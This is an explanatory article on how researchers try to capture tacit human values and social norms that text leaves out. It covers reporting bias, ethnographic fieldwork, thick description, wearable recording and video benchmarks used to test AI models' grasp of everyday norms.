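# Ways to capture tacit human values that written text leaves out

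## What do written records leave out about human values?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they know about human values from text. Developers first train a model on a very large body of existing writing by having it predict how each passage continues. To predict well, the model has to learn patterns in what people praise, condemn, apologise for and expect of one another, so it learns a good deal about values that nobody set out to teach. Human raters then compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and further training steers the model towards the kind of answer they pick. Developers also write principles down. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes written constitutions, scoring rubrics and automatic checks as the main ways developers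 now improve models.

Nearly all of this material is either writing or a judgement about writing. A tacit value is something a person cares about and acts on without stating it, or without being able to state it fully, so it can easily go unwritten. In an invented example, a care worker serves afternoon tea in a residential home, where one resident has a tremor. The worker could fill her cup in five seconds, but sets the pot in front of her and waits while she pours, which takes two minutes and leaves some of the tea in the saucer. The home's records for that afternoon contain only the line "tea, one cup". No document records what the worker cared about during those two minutes, perhaps the resident's independence or how the others at the table saw her.

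### Reporting bias

Researchers who tried to extract common knowledge from text met this problem well before today's models. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) named it reporting bias, the mismatch between how often things happen or matter and how often people write about them. They looked up word counts in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" about 725,000 times and "hugged" about 610,000. "Was late" was about fifteen times as common as "was on time". A program that used such counts to estimate how often things happen would rank murder as more common than breathing.

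One explanation starts from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Writers therefore leave out what everyone already knows. People also prefer to write about what interests them, such as murder rather than breathing.

Text still contains some evidence about values. Gordon and Van Durme also proposed that the more people value something, the more readily they report it, even when it is unsurprising. Accounts of a forest fire, for example, list the homes and people lost but seldom the deer. Text can also reveal assumptions that nobody states, as when someone who writes "both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs. Similarly, a daughter who complains in writing that staff rush her mother through meals records a value that would probably go unwritten if the staff took their time. Text therefore probably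 captures violations of a value better than it captures people routinely upholding it.

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a large enough corpus would make up for what writers leave out. It studied vision-language models, which learn from images paired with captions, because the image shows what the caption omits. The researchers used Grice's principles to predict that caption writers would skip four kinds of information: where objects are relative to one another, how many there are, what comes before or after, and what is absent. They searched the training data of three open families of models for words such as "left of", "before" and "not", then read samples of 100 matches to weed out false ones, such as "jeans under $25", where "under" refers to price. They estimated that in LAION, a collection of some two billion web images with captions,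 0.1% of captions described a spatial relation, 0.1% a negation, 0.2% a temporal relation and 1.7% a count, compared with 3.2% that contained the word "black".

The models had matching weaknesses. When choosing the right caption for a picture, where guessing yields 25%, OpenCLIP models, which learn only from LAION, scored between 26% and 31% on spatial relations. They scored around 12% on negation because they ignored the word "not". People scored 100%. Across 32 OpenCLIP models that differed in size and training data, more computation brought no gain on spatial or temporal relations and very little on negation. Counting improved, but so slowly that reaching human level would take several orders of magnitude more computation. Captions translated from other languages did not help either.

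The title makes a stronger claim about scale than the evidence supports. The scaling results cover only one family of models, and a scaling curve is an extrapolation. Closed commercial models did much better. OpenAI's o1 scored 97% or more on spatial and temporal questions, though only 65% on negation. The makers of these models keep the training data secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether scale or deliberate data collection explains the higher scores.

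People supplied more of the missing information when asked for it. Kamath and colleagues gave crowdworkers the same 100 photographs with different instructions. Under the instruction from COCO, a widely used caption dataset, 2 captions in 100 contained a negation and 2 a temporal relation. When the instructions asked for counts, positions, negations and temporal relations, 52 contained a negation and 44 a temporal relation. When they asked only for counts and positions, at most 1 caption in 100 contained a temporal relation. Using the COCO instruction but requiring at least 50 words produced more counts and positions, but no negations or temporal relations. In a small follow-up, the researchers fine-tuned a model on data with about as many counting examples as their instructions had drawn out. Its counting score rose modestly, from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% for the same quantity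 of ordinary data, so the gain came mostly from the content of the data rather than its volume.

### Why a value goes unwritten

How easily a value missing from written records can be recovered depends on why it is missing. Some omissions can be recovered just by asking. For example, a person who captions a photograph of a dog and a cat won't mention that it contains no parrots, but can say so if asked.

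Some values are too obvious to state. Staff at a care home don't write that residents are adults who may do things for themselves, because every reader of the records knows it. This is the simplest form of reporting bias, and asking people directly is usually enough to correct it.

*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) also draws on psychological research suggesting that people may not recognise some deeply rooted values until a situation brings them into play. The care worker may never have thought about the teapot. If the manager ruled that staff must pour all hot drinks, the worker might feel a sharp objection and so notice the value behind it.

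People can also find it hard to put a value into words even when they are well aware of it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, because people know more than they can tell. Spangher and colleagues looked for something like it in 317 million human judgements of 2.8 million texts, across seven fields that ranged from mathematics to jokes. They compared a model given only scores on explicit criteria, which a program could check or an AI judge could apply from a description, with a model that was also given the texts and learned directly from people's choices. The model with the texts predicted human choices better in all seven fields. The gaps were widest in peer review and creative writing, where the explicit criteria failed to capture 34% to 39% of the predictable shared preference. The researchers claim to have ruled out rival explanations, such as overlooked criteria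 and weak judges, but not to have measured tacit knowledge itself. Their data also concern the merit of texts, which is quite different from how to treat people. Still, people evidently agree on things that a long search failed to turn into written criteria, and a model can learn some of them from people's choices alone.

Finally, people withhold values. Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, skews what people report about themselves. The care worker may have waited partly because they were fonder of this resident than of the others, which is awkward to admit. Or the worker may omit the slow pouring from the record because the manager wants the round finished by half past four.

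A value can be missing from the written record for several of these reasons at once, and a method that addresses one reason does little for another. For example, asking people directly will not reveal a value they have never noticed, and people who would rather hide a value may offer a more presentable one instead.

### Values, norms and preferences

Values, norms and preferences are different things, though writers on AI often use the words interchangeably. A value is something a person cares about that guides conduct across many situations. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) point out that values often act only indirectly, by shaping routines and norms. A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave in a particular situation. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026)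 describe norms as, among other things, dependent on context, followed automatically and enforced by others through social sanction. A preference is a ranking of one option above another.

A care home worker might leave the pot on the table instead of pouring for a resident, breaking a staff norm of keeping the trolley moving because of some value the worker holds. This preference is easy to record, but it could reflect a concern for the resident's dignity, a belief that pouring exercises her grip, or a wish to stand still for two minutes. As Tzeng and Dignum note, different values can lead to the same behaviour, so even a long log of choices may not show which value produced them.

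Written text already supplies a lot of information about social norms. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) argues that models inevitably absorb society's tacit norms and conventions, and that researchers should use them to make these explicit. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) give that view solid support in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They asked 555 Americans to rate how appropriate various acts are in various places, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus, with 555 combinations in all. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came closer to the average ratings than any participant did. The comparison somewhat favored the model, since it had to estimate the average while people gave their own opinions. But in a follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday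 norms*, 320 people also estimated the average, and six models still beat the average person.

The models' mistakes were systematic, though, and different models made similar ones. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.7 on a scale from 0 to 9, while people gave it an average of 6.4. In the follow-up, estimates that combined people and models were more accurate than those of either alone, because people and models made different mistakes.

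Language models do less well outside the United States. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared four models with survey ratings of 150 scenarios from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The models estimated differences between societies at less than half their measured size. They also ranked the societies poorly, with a correlation between estimated and surveyed ratings of 0.23 to 0.33 for the average scenario. They did best on kissing and flirting and badly on talking or reading a newspaper. One possible reason is that people write more openly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar, as would be expected from reporting bias. Eriksson and colleagues call this explanation provisional because the survey covered only 15 behaviours. Their samples also consisted largely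 of students.

A perfect score on such tests would show only knowledge of norms. A model could predict that most people approve of letting a resident pour her own tea, yet contain no information about what this worker was protecting or what the worker would give up for it.

Research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, has mostly not made these distinctions. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment, selected from 576 that cite four influential works in the field. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, while 90% treated values as measurable. Preferences stood in for values in 82% of the papers, and 91% named no specific group whose values a model should follow.

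These percentages are approximate. At least two readers assessed each paper. They agreed 89% of the time on whether it treated values as measurable but only 75% of the time on whether it defined them, which is weak agreement after correcting for chance. The four starting works all come from research on training models on human preferences, so a high share of preference-based papers was likely. The sample ends in 2024. Even allowing generously for these limitations, a large part of the field has treated values as measurable without defining them, and has mainly measured which of two answers a rater, or sometimes another AI model, preferred.

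### Evidence beyond the existing corpus

The alternative is elicitation, which means gathering new evidence of what people value instead of using existing writing. "Non-textual" is a loose name for this evidence. It fits a video of the tea round or a recording of the worker's heart rate, but some of the evidence is text. Interviews and group deliberation produce words that would not exist if nobody had asked the question or brought the group together, and an ethnographer's notes on a month in the care home describe things that no one there would have written down. All of this material is missing from the corpus, and some of it may be lost again when developers train a model on it.

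Three questions apply to every method of capturing the values that written records leave out. What does it capture that existing text does not? How much money and time does it take, and how much does it intrude on the people involved? What bias does it add? For example, a care worker who knows that a researcher is watching may be more patient than usual.

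## What can ethnography find that people do not write down?

Ethnographers study a group by living or working among its members and interpreting what they do. Their main technique is participant observation, which means joining in daily life while watching it. The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski did much to establish the technique with fieldwork in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea from 1915 to 1918. Participant observation is well suited to studying tacit values because a researcher can see people act on values they have never noticed, cannot put into words or would rather not admit.

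### How fieldwork works

Fieldwork usually lasts one to three years, according to *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026), a review of what anthropology could offer AI. A researcher who joined the care home's tea round for one afternoon would see the worker wait while the resident poured. Over a winter, the researcher would also see whether the worker still waited when two colleagues were off sick, or when the manager was standing in the doorway. Seeing the same act under different conditions gives some idea of what the worker will give up for a value, which is hard to learn from a single choice.

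The researcher writes field notes every day, while the details are fresh. Good notes separate what happened from what the researcher thinks it meant, so the interpretation can change later without damaging the record. Staff who have worked in a home for ten years no longer notice most of its routines, but a researcher who is new there has to learn them one at a time and can write each one down.

Ethnographers also interview people, then compare what they say with what they do. *Seeing It from Other Eyes* (Cury, Whitworth and colleagues, 2024) describes a participant, Raquel, who told the researchers that playing backgammon on her phone was an unimportant part of her day. Recordings from a device she wore showed her playing much more often than she had suggested. When the researchers raised this in a later interview, she talked about feeling stuck, lonely and unsure about her future. The recordings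 alone showed only a habit, but they helped the researchers ask a much better question.

Norms are easiest to see when someone breaks them. A new researcher often does this by accident. In a care home, for instance, they might sit in a chair that everyone else knows is a particular resident's, and the reaction reveals a rule nobody mentioned. Some researchers break norms on purpose. In the 1960s the sociologist Harold Garfinkel had students behave like lodgers in their own family homes, which bewildered and often angered their relatives. Deliberate breaches would be hard to justify in a care home, where residents cannot easily walk away, so an ethnographer there would mostly have to wait for accidents.

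The researcher then takes interpretations back to the people concerned. Cury's team chose a clip in which a participant, Aisha, washed dishes quietly while her stepmother spoke to her sternly, partly in Fula, a West African language. The researcher took this for a scolding. Before they started the clip, Aisha asked whether they were going to watch "the fight". She saw it as a dispute between two people, and explained the relationship and the cultural background that made it one.

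### Thick description

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the standard example of why watching is not enough. Two boys rapidly close their right eyes. One has a twitch, while the other is signalling to a friend. A third boy might make the same movement to mock the wink. A thin description records only the movement, which is the same in all three cases. A thick description includes what the movement means to the people involved. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz took up the idea in his essay *Thick Description* (1973), where he pointed out that a wink and a twitch would look the same on film of the eyelids alone.

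Schmer-Galunder recounts Geertz's best-known example, which is about cockfights in Bali. Two owners would often bet at even odds when one bird was plainly weaker, and a man might stake a large part of his yearly income on a fight he was likely to lose. These bets make no sense as a way to win money. Geertz interpreted them as a way to show loyalty to allies and save face, so a man who refused a bad bet might have lost something he cared about more than the money.

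In the care home, a thin description would record that a worker put a teapot on a table and stood beside it for two minutes. A thick description might add that the worker was treating the resident as a host at her own table, and would support this with what the worker did on other days and what the worker later said about the teapot.

Geertz's remark about the camera applies only to the movement itself. A longer recording that showed the friend grinning back and the prank that followed would settle most cases, and ethnographers also rely on that sort of evidence. The advantage of thick description therefore comes mainly from gathering more context and asking people about it. Its weakness is that several interpretations can fit the same events. If the worker was just resting sore feet, a vivid and well-supported account of the resident's dignity would still be wrong, and no score would reveal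 the mistake.

### The case for using it in AI

Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study and a former acting director of the White House science office, brought the idea to AI in a lecture at Oxford in October 2023. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson*, she argued that existing approaches to alignment are too thin because they concentrate on the technical problem of encoding values. "Thick alignment" would also examine the setting in which people use a system, including their purposes and incentives, who holds power, and what the system means to them. This programme is broad and doesn't specify a procedure. The overview's main example is the year of consultation behind the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. That consultation drew on many affected groups but was not fieldwork.

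Schmer-Galunder argues more specifically against the assumption that a system can infer values from behaviour. In many societies, a person who receives a gift should give one in return, but only after a delay. Doing so at once turns the gift into a transaction. A system that learned from a log of exchanges might well treat the fastest return as the most generous. On this view, an act's worth depends on the relationships around it, which behavioural data usually leaves out.

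The argument is strongest against systems that learn only from clicks or purchases. It is weaker against language models, because their training data very probably includes many published ethnographies, including Geertz's. New fieldwork would add most in ordinary settings that ethnographers have rarely studied. Schmer-Galunder also argues that values make poor targets for optimisation, even when they are precisely defined. If that is right, there is less reason to turn field notes into training data and more reason to use ethnography to check how AI systems affect people.

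Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, propose that ethnographers study how people use AI systems in real situations and judge whether the answers fit the context the user had in mind. They point out that people navigate their own culture largely by intuition and struggle to explain it systematically, so collecting more statements about a culture will not capture it. A model could score 90% on a test of cultural facts and still handle a conversation badly. They have not tested this method, so it's unclear whether two ethnographers would reach the same verdict on the same model.

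*Nothing Comes Without Its World* (Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, 2024) offers the most concrete proposal for training. The human raters whose choices steer a model's training usually record only which answer they prefer. In the paper's hypothetical example, a rater asks for advice about stress, and the model offers one answer with practical tips and another with sympathy. The rater is under acute stress and picks sympathy, and the model then learns that sympathetic answers are better in general.

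Their remedy, situated annotation, would record each judgement together with the values behind it and the situation of the person who made it. Paid annotators would do this while developers build the model. Users would continue once the model is in use, because some values emerge only in situations that nobody foresaw. People find their own values hard to express, so the annotators would need help, perhaps from games designed to draw out tacit knowledge or interviews based on photographs. The proposal draws on the feminist philosopher Donna Haraway, who argued that what people can know depends on their position.

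Situated annotation would preserve information that current methods discard, and asking people for reasons also makes them think harder about their answers. But Arzberger and colleagues describe a situation as a nearly infinite number of factors, including mood, culture, religion and past experience. Someone has to choose which of these to record, and many annotators would not want to tell an employer about their mood or religion. Checking quality is also harder, because developers often catch careless annotators with questions that have a known right answer, and questions about values often have none. Arzberger and colleagues present the proposal as a research agenda and did not test it.

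### A workshop study in South Asia

In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) studied what people notice when asked to judge pictures of their own culture. They worked with 37 people, 15 from India and 11 each from Pakistan and Sri Lanka. Each participant wrote image-generator prompts that combined an identity with a place or event, such as a group of Punjabi women in front of the Wazir Khan Mosque in Lahore. A researcher generated the images and sent them back.

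Participants first worked alone, commenting on whether each of their images was a good representation of their cultural experience. The researchers deliberately left "good" and "representation" undefined. The participants then met in workshops of about four hours, in person in Pakistan and Sri Lanka and in two online groups for India. They discussed the images, tried to improve them by rewriting prompts, and talked about how to judge them. The researchers sorted the comments into five kinds of fault.

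| Kind of fault | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | A real object looks wrong | Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower had the wrong form |
| Missingness | Something people expect is absent | Pictures of Sri Lanka had no beaches, post offices or railway stations |
| Specificity | The details belong to another group or region | A sari suggested a different part of India |
| Coherence | Things or behaviour do not belong together | People were boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship |
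| Connotation | Every detail is possible, but the picture implies something false or demeaning | All the Pakistani men had beards |

Standard evaluations compare generated images with reference photographs, measure the variety of skin tones or ask anonymous crowdworkers for a score. These methods can assess an image of the Lotus Tower, because there is only one and it has a definite shape, but they are poorly suited to judging an image of boats at a gurdwara. Few people would write that one does not go boating at a gurdwara, and captions rarely mention what a photograph does not contain. When the picture broke this expectation, much as Garfinkel's students did, the participant could state the norm immediately. Another participant objected to an image of women wearing jewellery at a press club. She said that women go there to protest, and that these looked as if they were at a picnic.

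People could not always say what was wrong with a picture, even when it was in front of them. Some could say only that there was "a vibe" or "an energy" about it. Qadri and colleagues take this as a sign that some of what people know will not fit into a scoring rubric. Similarly, Spangher's team found that a long list of written criteria fails to capture everything that people's judgements have in common.

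The discussions also showed that this knowledge is so local that an evaluator from the right country could easily miss it. One Pakistani participant described ten days of celebrations for the festival of Nauroz in Skardu, in the north of the country, including contests to see whose egg breaks first. Another knew it as a day of music and sport, and a third had never heard of anyone celebrating it in Lahore or Karachi. A Kashmiri woman explained that adding women in hijabs might make a picture more diverse elsewhere in India, but in Kashmir it only shows the majority.

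Most of these findings concern norms and local facts. Values came out more clearly where participants agreed about what Pakistan looks like but wanted different things from a picture of it. Some wanted pictures of Pakistani women to include Western clothes so that the country would look modern, while others thought this would represent a small minority at the expense of everyone else. One participant said officials would want a spotless image of Pakistan, whereas the group wanted the stray cats and electricity poles left in.

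Qadri and colleagues held workshops about images rather than doing long fieldwork, so they heard what people said about pictures but did not observe their daily lives. They also did not run standard metrics on the same images, so the study cannot show how many of the faults those metrics would have caught. Image generators have improved since, which may have fixed some of the faults, but the comments are still good evidence of what people notice. The study leaves open how developers should use such findings to change a model.

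### Wearable recording

Cury and colleagues, who work at the consultancy ReD Associates and at Meta, propose a way to observe daily life without a researcher in the room. Participants wear glasses or another device that records what they see and hear. Between 2018 and 2024, the team collected more than 1,000 hours of recordings in the United States. In one study, 13 people recorded their lives at home for four to six hours a day over about two weeks. Cury and colleagues treat the footage as one part of an ethnography, alongside interviews, home visits and diaries, whereas computer-vision researchers use similar footage to build benchmarks.

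The other parts matter because the footage seldom shows why people do what they do. In one recording, a mother called Amy gives her baby a piece of orange and announces that it is his first citrus fruit. Amy had told the researchers that her parents fled Vietnam as refugees and rarely spoke about the past, and that she has no photographs or stories from her own infancy. She wanted her son to have a record because it was "his story". Someone who watched only the video would see an affectionate parent but could not know what the record meant to her.

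The team collected explanations like this by asking participants to say aloud what they were doing, why, and how they felt about it. Participants also wrote a diary entry each evening and later watched selected clips with a researcher. Much of the evidence about values is therefore still in words, but people would not otherwise have produced them. The recordings also captured moments that a visitor would rarely see. One participant, Linda, had described furniture-making as a hobby, and her recordings showed her doing it through the night to cope with insomnia.

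The results influenced AI development at Meta through decisions about which information wearable AI systems should sense and store, rather than through training on field notes.

### Time and money

A traditional ethnography takes one to three years of fieldwork in one community, and writing it up takes longer. Most of the money goes on the researcher's time. If a researcher costs an employer $80,000 a year, the fieldwork costs $80,000 to $240,000 before travel, translation or any payment to participants. At that rate, spending one year in each of the 90 societies that Eriksson's team surveyed about everyday norms would cost about $7 million. A large AI company could afford that. The delay is probably the bigger obstacle, because a company can send out many ethnographers at once but cannot do a year of fieldwork in a care home in a month.

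Shorter methods save time by giving up the researcher's long stay with the people studied. The South Asian study used about 16 hours of workshops, plus individual judgements and extensive transcription and translation. Wearable devices let one researcher follow several people at once, but someone still has to review the material. Watching 1,000 hours of footage once, at 40 hours a week, takes 25 weeks. AI tools can transcribe and summarise recordings and code ethnographic texts by theme. This reduces the labour but risks losing the meaning that made the material worth collecting.

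Fieldwork also intrudes on people more than most research does. Cury and colleagues barred participants from recording outdoors or in public, required consent from anyone else recorded, and let participants delete whatever they liked. In a care home, some residents could not give informed consent to a camera on a worker's glasses, which might rule out the method.

### Biases and the ethnographers' replies

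Researchers notice what their background prepares them to notice. Schmer-Galunder acknowledges that anthropology developed many of its concepts in the service of colonial administration and imposed outside categories on the people it studied. One reply is that anthropologists have spent most of a century confronting those failures, whereas AI research has hardly begun to confront its own. Anthropologists now try to state their position openly and check their interpretations with participants, as Cury's team did with Aisha. This catches some errors but will miss others, because participants may agree out of politeness or prefer the more flattering of two explanations.

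Gatekeepers, the people who give a researcher access to a group, influence whom the researcher meets. A care home manager might suggest shadowing the most patient member of staff. In the South Asian study, local partners recruited through institutions, earlier research participants and their own professional networks. Of the 37 participants, 31 had an undergraduate or postgraduate education and 30 were under 35. Qadri and colleagues argue that local partners know which social differences matter in each country. An outsider could easily miss, for example, that Hindus are a minority in Pakistan and Sri Lanka but not in India. That is a good reason to work with local partners, but their recruitment still mostly missed older people and those with little schooling.

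The samples are also small and purposive, meaning that researchers choose people for relevant differences rather than at random. Ethnographers answer that they aim for transferability, which means describing a case in enough detail for others to judge whether it resembles their own. They are not trying to estimate how common something is. This answer is reasonable as long as no one uses the sample to make such estimates. One participant's objection to boats at a gurdwara shows that some people object, but a sample of 37 cannot show what share of Indians would. Developers who train a model for hundreds of millions of users need to know both that an objection exists and how common it is.

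Finally, people behave differently when someone is watching. Ethnographers traditionally reply that nobody can keep up a performance for a year, especially when short of staff. Cury and colleagues similarly report that participants were conscious of their wearable devices at first, but that the devices became part of the routine within a few days. This was the researchers' impression, and they did not measure how much behaviour changed. Participants also decided when to record, which protected their privacy but let them leave out whatever embarrassed them. Wearable recording is therefore probably better at revealing values that people have not noticed than values they want to hide.

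### In defence of thin description

Some anthropologists think their colleagues overvalue thick description. Qadri and colleagues report that Annelise Riles found it limited for studying global phenomena that span many cultures, since no researcher can live everywhere they occur. John Jackson valued thin description as an empirical baseline that is necessary but not sufficient.

The 90-society survey was thin research, based on ratings of short scenarios, but it showed that language models understate cultural differences. Fieldwork in a single village could not have shown this, however long it lasted. But the survey covered only scenarios its designers had thought to include, and boating at a gurdwara would probably not occur to anyone writing such a list. Fieldwork and workshops can supply questions of that kind, and a survey can then measure how many people share the answer.

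## Can video show norms that nobody states?

Cameras can record thousands of ordinary situations at once, while an ethnographer can watch only one place at a time. Cameras also keep details that a written account usually leaves out. Someone describing the tea round might write that the worker let the resident pour. A recording with sound would also show that the worker stood a step back and looked away while the resident steadied the spout, and whether the worker said "take your time" warmly or wearily. A camera in the corridor would show whether a worker stops the trolley for a resident with a walking frame or the resident squeezes against the wall to let it pass. People manage distance, timing, gaze, tone and right of way mostly without thinking, so they seldom write about them.

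Much of the research uses egocentric video, which a wearable camera records from the wearer's point of view. A standard source is *Ego4D*, a collection of about 3,650 hours of everyday activity from more than 900 people in nine countries. *Ego4D* contrasts such footage with photographs on the internet, which exist because a photographer chose to take them. An always-on camera removes one cause of reporting bias because it also records moments that nobody would think worth mentioning. However, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that long stretches of routine separate the important events, and that the wearer's hands often hide the objects they are handling.

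### EgoNormia

EgoNormia, released in 2025, tests whether AI models understand the norms that apply in this kind of footage. It has 1,853 multiple-choice questions on clips from 1,077 Ego4D videos. The questions cover seven kinds of physical social norm: safety, privacy, proxemics (the distance people keep from one another), politeness, cooperation, coordination, and communication, which includes making your intentions clear.

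Each clip comes with three tasks. The model first chooses the most appropriate next action from five options, one of which is "none". It then chooses the best justification for that action, again from five. Finally, it marks every sensible action, not just the best one. The main score counts a question as correct only if the model gets both the action and the justification right, so random guessing would score about 4%.

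The wrong answers are unusually good because each would be right in a different situation. A model first described each scene. OpenAI's GPT-4o then invented three variations with different roles or intentions, and wrote a suitable action for each. In the example that the creators gave GPT-4o, a person is walking a dog beside a road, and the right action is to use a leash. The other options are to carry the dog, which would suit a small dog in a muddy field, to coax it with a treat, which would suit a stray, or to let it lead by its harness, which would suit a guide dog. The model being tested therefore has to work out which situation it is looking at.

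GPT-4o scored 17.7% when it saw only the questions, 21.0% when it also had a written description of the scene, and 39.8% when it had the video. People scored 92.4%. The video appeared to help GPT-4o much more than the description, which raised its score by only 3.3 points.

### How much of the gain came from seeing?

That comparison overstates what video adds. EgoNormia deliberately excluded questions whose answer was obvious without the scene, so the score for the questions alone was bound to be low and does not show how often people could work out everyday norms from text. Another model wrote the scene descriptions, and a reader could not have recovered any important detail it left out. A stronger reasoning model scored 41.5% from the descriptions alone, slightly more than GPT-4o scored with the video. Some of the apparent benefit of video therefore came from GPT-4o's weakness at reasoning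 about the descriptions.

Two newer studies found that a good description helps much more than a picture. *NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of still images from 16 countries. The images in each pair differ in one culturally important detail, such as whether a plate given as a gift in Japan shows three fish or four. (The Japanese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death".) The model must classify each image as following a local norm, violating one or doing neither. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave models an ordinary goal in a simulated scene, such as reaching a building across the road, and checked whether the plan respected a norm that was not in the instructions.

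| Test | Model | With the visual scene | With a description | Who chose what to describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoNormia | GPT-4o | 39.8% | 21.0%, without the video | A model summarising the clip |
| Yerukola and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 45.3%, without the image | The prompts used to create or find the images |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 21.6% | 67.1%, alongside the image | People who picked out the relevant facts |

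The scores measure different things, so they can only be compared within each row. The last column probably explains most of the pattern. A description such as "a pair of chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice" leaves out the wallpaper, the lighting and the other diners, and gives the model only the detail that matters. Whoever wrote it already knew the norm, or at least knew which detail to look for.

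The models' main difficulty seems to be noticing what matters, although they also lack knowledge, since even GPT-5.2 with descriptions got fewer than half of the image pairs right. In Zhao and colleagues' simulations, three leading models reached their goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the unstated norm in only 24.7%, compared with 63.8% when the researchers stated the rule. Unless they were told the rule, they never washed a used dish. Giving Gemini 3 Pro five general norms from a large database raised its compliance by only three percentage points, whereas describing the relevant facts of the scene worked almost as well as stating the rule. This fits the earlier finding that language models predict everyday norms well when the situation is described in the question.

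A recording lets someone come back a year later with a new question, such as whether staff stand or sit when they talk to residents, whereas a written description includes only what its writer thought mattered at the time. This advantage of video over text differs from the one EgoNormia's scores suggest.

### The norms were already in words

EgoNormia also provides little evidence about norms that people cannot state. GPT-4o drafted the answers, and at least two human annotators had to agree on the best action. Annotators could write their own answer if every option was wrong, but they still had to put it into words, so the test could not include a norm that neither the model nor the annotators could express. EgoNormia shows that seeing a scene helps a model choose which expressible norm applies, but it does not show that video uncovers norms missing from text.

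Yerukola and colleagues likewise took their norms from existing text collections and turned them into images. They had to drop norms that are hard to see, such as remaining humble or using honorific titles. They also dropped a custom in which the bride's family gives a Japanese tea set, because a picture does not show which family gave it. Video captures such relationships only if someone mentions them.

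Yerukola and colleagues also searched a large collection of web images for natural photographs of their norms. Such photographs make up only 7.2% of the final pairs, and the rest are AI-generated or AI-edited. Web photographs evidently have gaps similar to those in web text, so using them instead of purpose-made recordings would lose much of the benefit of going beyond text.

Tone is missing from EgoNormia altogether, because its creators gave models silent frames.

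### Newer models and tests

The best score on EgoNormia in 2025 was 53.7%, and newer models do better on at least part of it. In *EgoGapBench*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash 543 of the questions, all of which involved another person doing something. It chose the right action 66.9% of the time. The two scores are not directly comparable, because Gemini did not have to choose a justification as well. The selected questions were probably also easier, since GPT-4o scored 56.7% on them, compared with 44.9% for choosing actions in EgoNormia's own evaluation.

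Jung and colleagues then replaced the "none" option with an action that was happening in the scene. Gemini's accuracy fell to 32.4%, and it chose the new option about half the time. Using an action from an unrelated video instead had little effect. The model apparently tended to choose whatever it could see someone doing. On the tea round, this would be like watching the resident pour and concluding that the worker should pour too.

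Some of EgoNormia's answers are also doubtful. In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had people review the answers, and the reviewers often disagreed with them, mainly because the answers gave too little weight to safety and coordination. For a clip of a person mowing a lawn, EgoNormia's answer is to rake up the clippings, but the reviewers thought the person should keep mowing the current strip.

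Li and colleagues built a replacement with no answer options. The model watches about five seconds of video, proposes reasonable next actions, and links each one to reasons and visible facts. The researchers compare the result with a reference, which people wrote for 190 clips and a model wrote for another 1,230. GPT-5.2 scored highest of the 12 models tested, at 0.385 out of 1. A low score can mean that the model proposed something reasonable that the reference omitted. When three people each suggested an action for 30 of the clips, their average match with the reference was 0.257, lower than every model's score on the full set. Li and colleagues warn that this was not a controlled comparison, but it still suggests that nobody should read these scores as measures of social competence.

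Agreement between annotators is more informative. When two people annotated the same clip independently, agreement was 0.91 for reasons and 0.81 for the list of reasonable actions, but only 0.61 for the single action they would choose. People seem to agree on what is acceptable but differ over what to put first. A test with one correct answer per clip hides these differences, which may well reflect people's values.

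Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) focus on timing in *AIRIS*. In November 2026, they released 8,000 questions about 357 first-person clips, and they tested 45 models. For each question, the model sees the clip only up to that point and must judge whether there is enough evidence to tell what the other person wants, and whether to step in. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best overall score, 0.726 out of 1. It was very good at identifying whom people were attending to, but when the right answer was that it was too early to tell, it guessed a specific intention 42% of the time. Letting some models reason at length before answering made them worse at holding back.

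The best of 45 models scored only 0.147 on getting the whole response right, from whether to act to exactly what to do or say. That is barely better than a model would do by never stepping in, which is correct in about 14% of cases. Several models scored exactly 0.144, and their other results are also what that approach would produce. A care worker who never helped anyone would leave the resident to pour her own tea, but this would not show that the worker respected her independence.

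This test gives models slightly more access to tone than EgoNormia does. Some models received the original sound, while the others received a transcript, which removes tone. Zhou and colleagues found no clear overall advantage for the models that received sound, so these models made little use of the tone in the recordings.

### What people do and what they value

As with the video of Amy and her baby, footage seldom shows why people do what they do. EgoNormia has a justification task, but GPT-4o wrote the justifications, and nobody asked the people in the clips for their reasons. Each justification is a general statement of under 20 words, such as "Small dogs need extra care to keep them clean and safe". A model could therefore choose every justification correctly without having learned why the person wearing the camera acted as they did.

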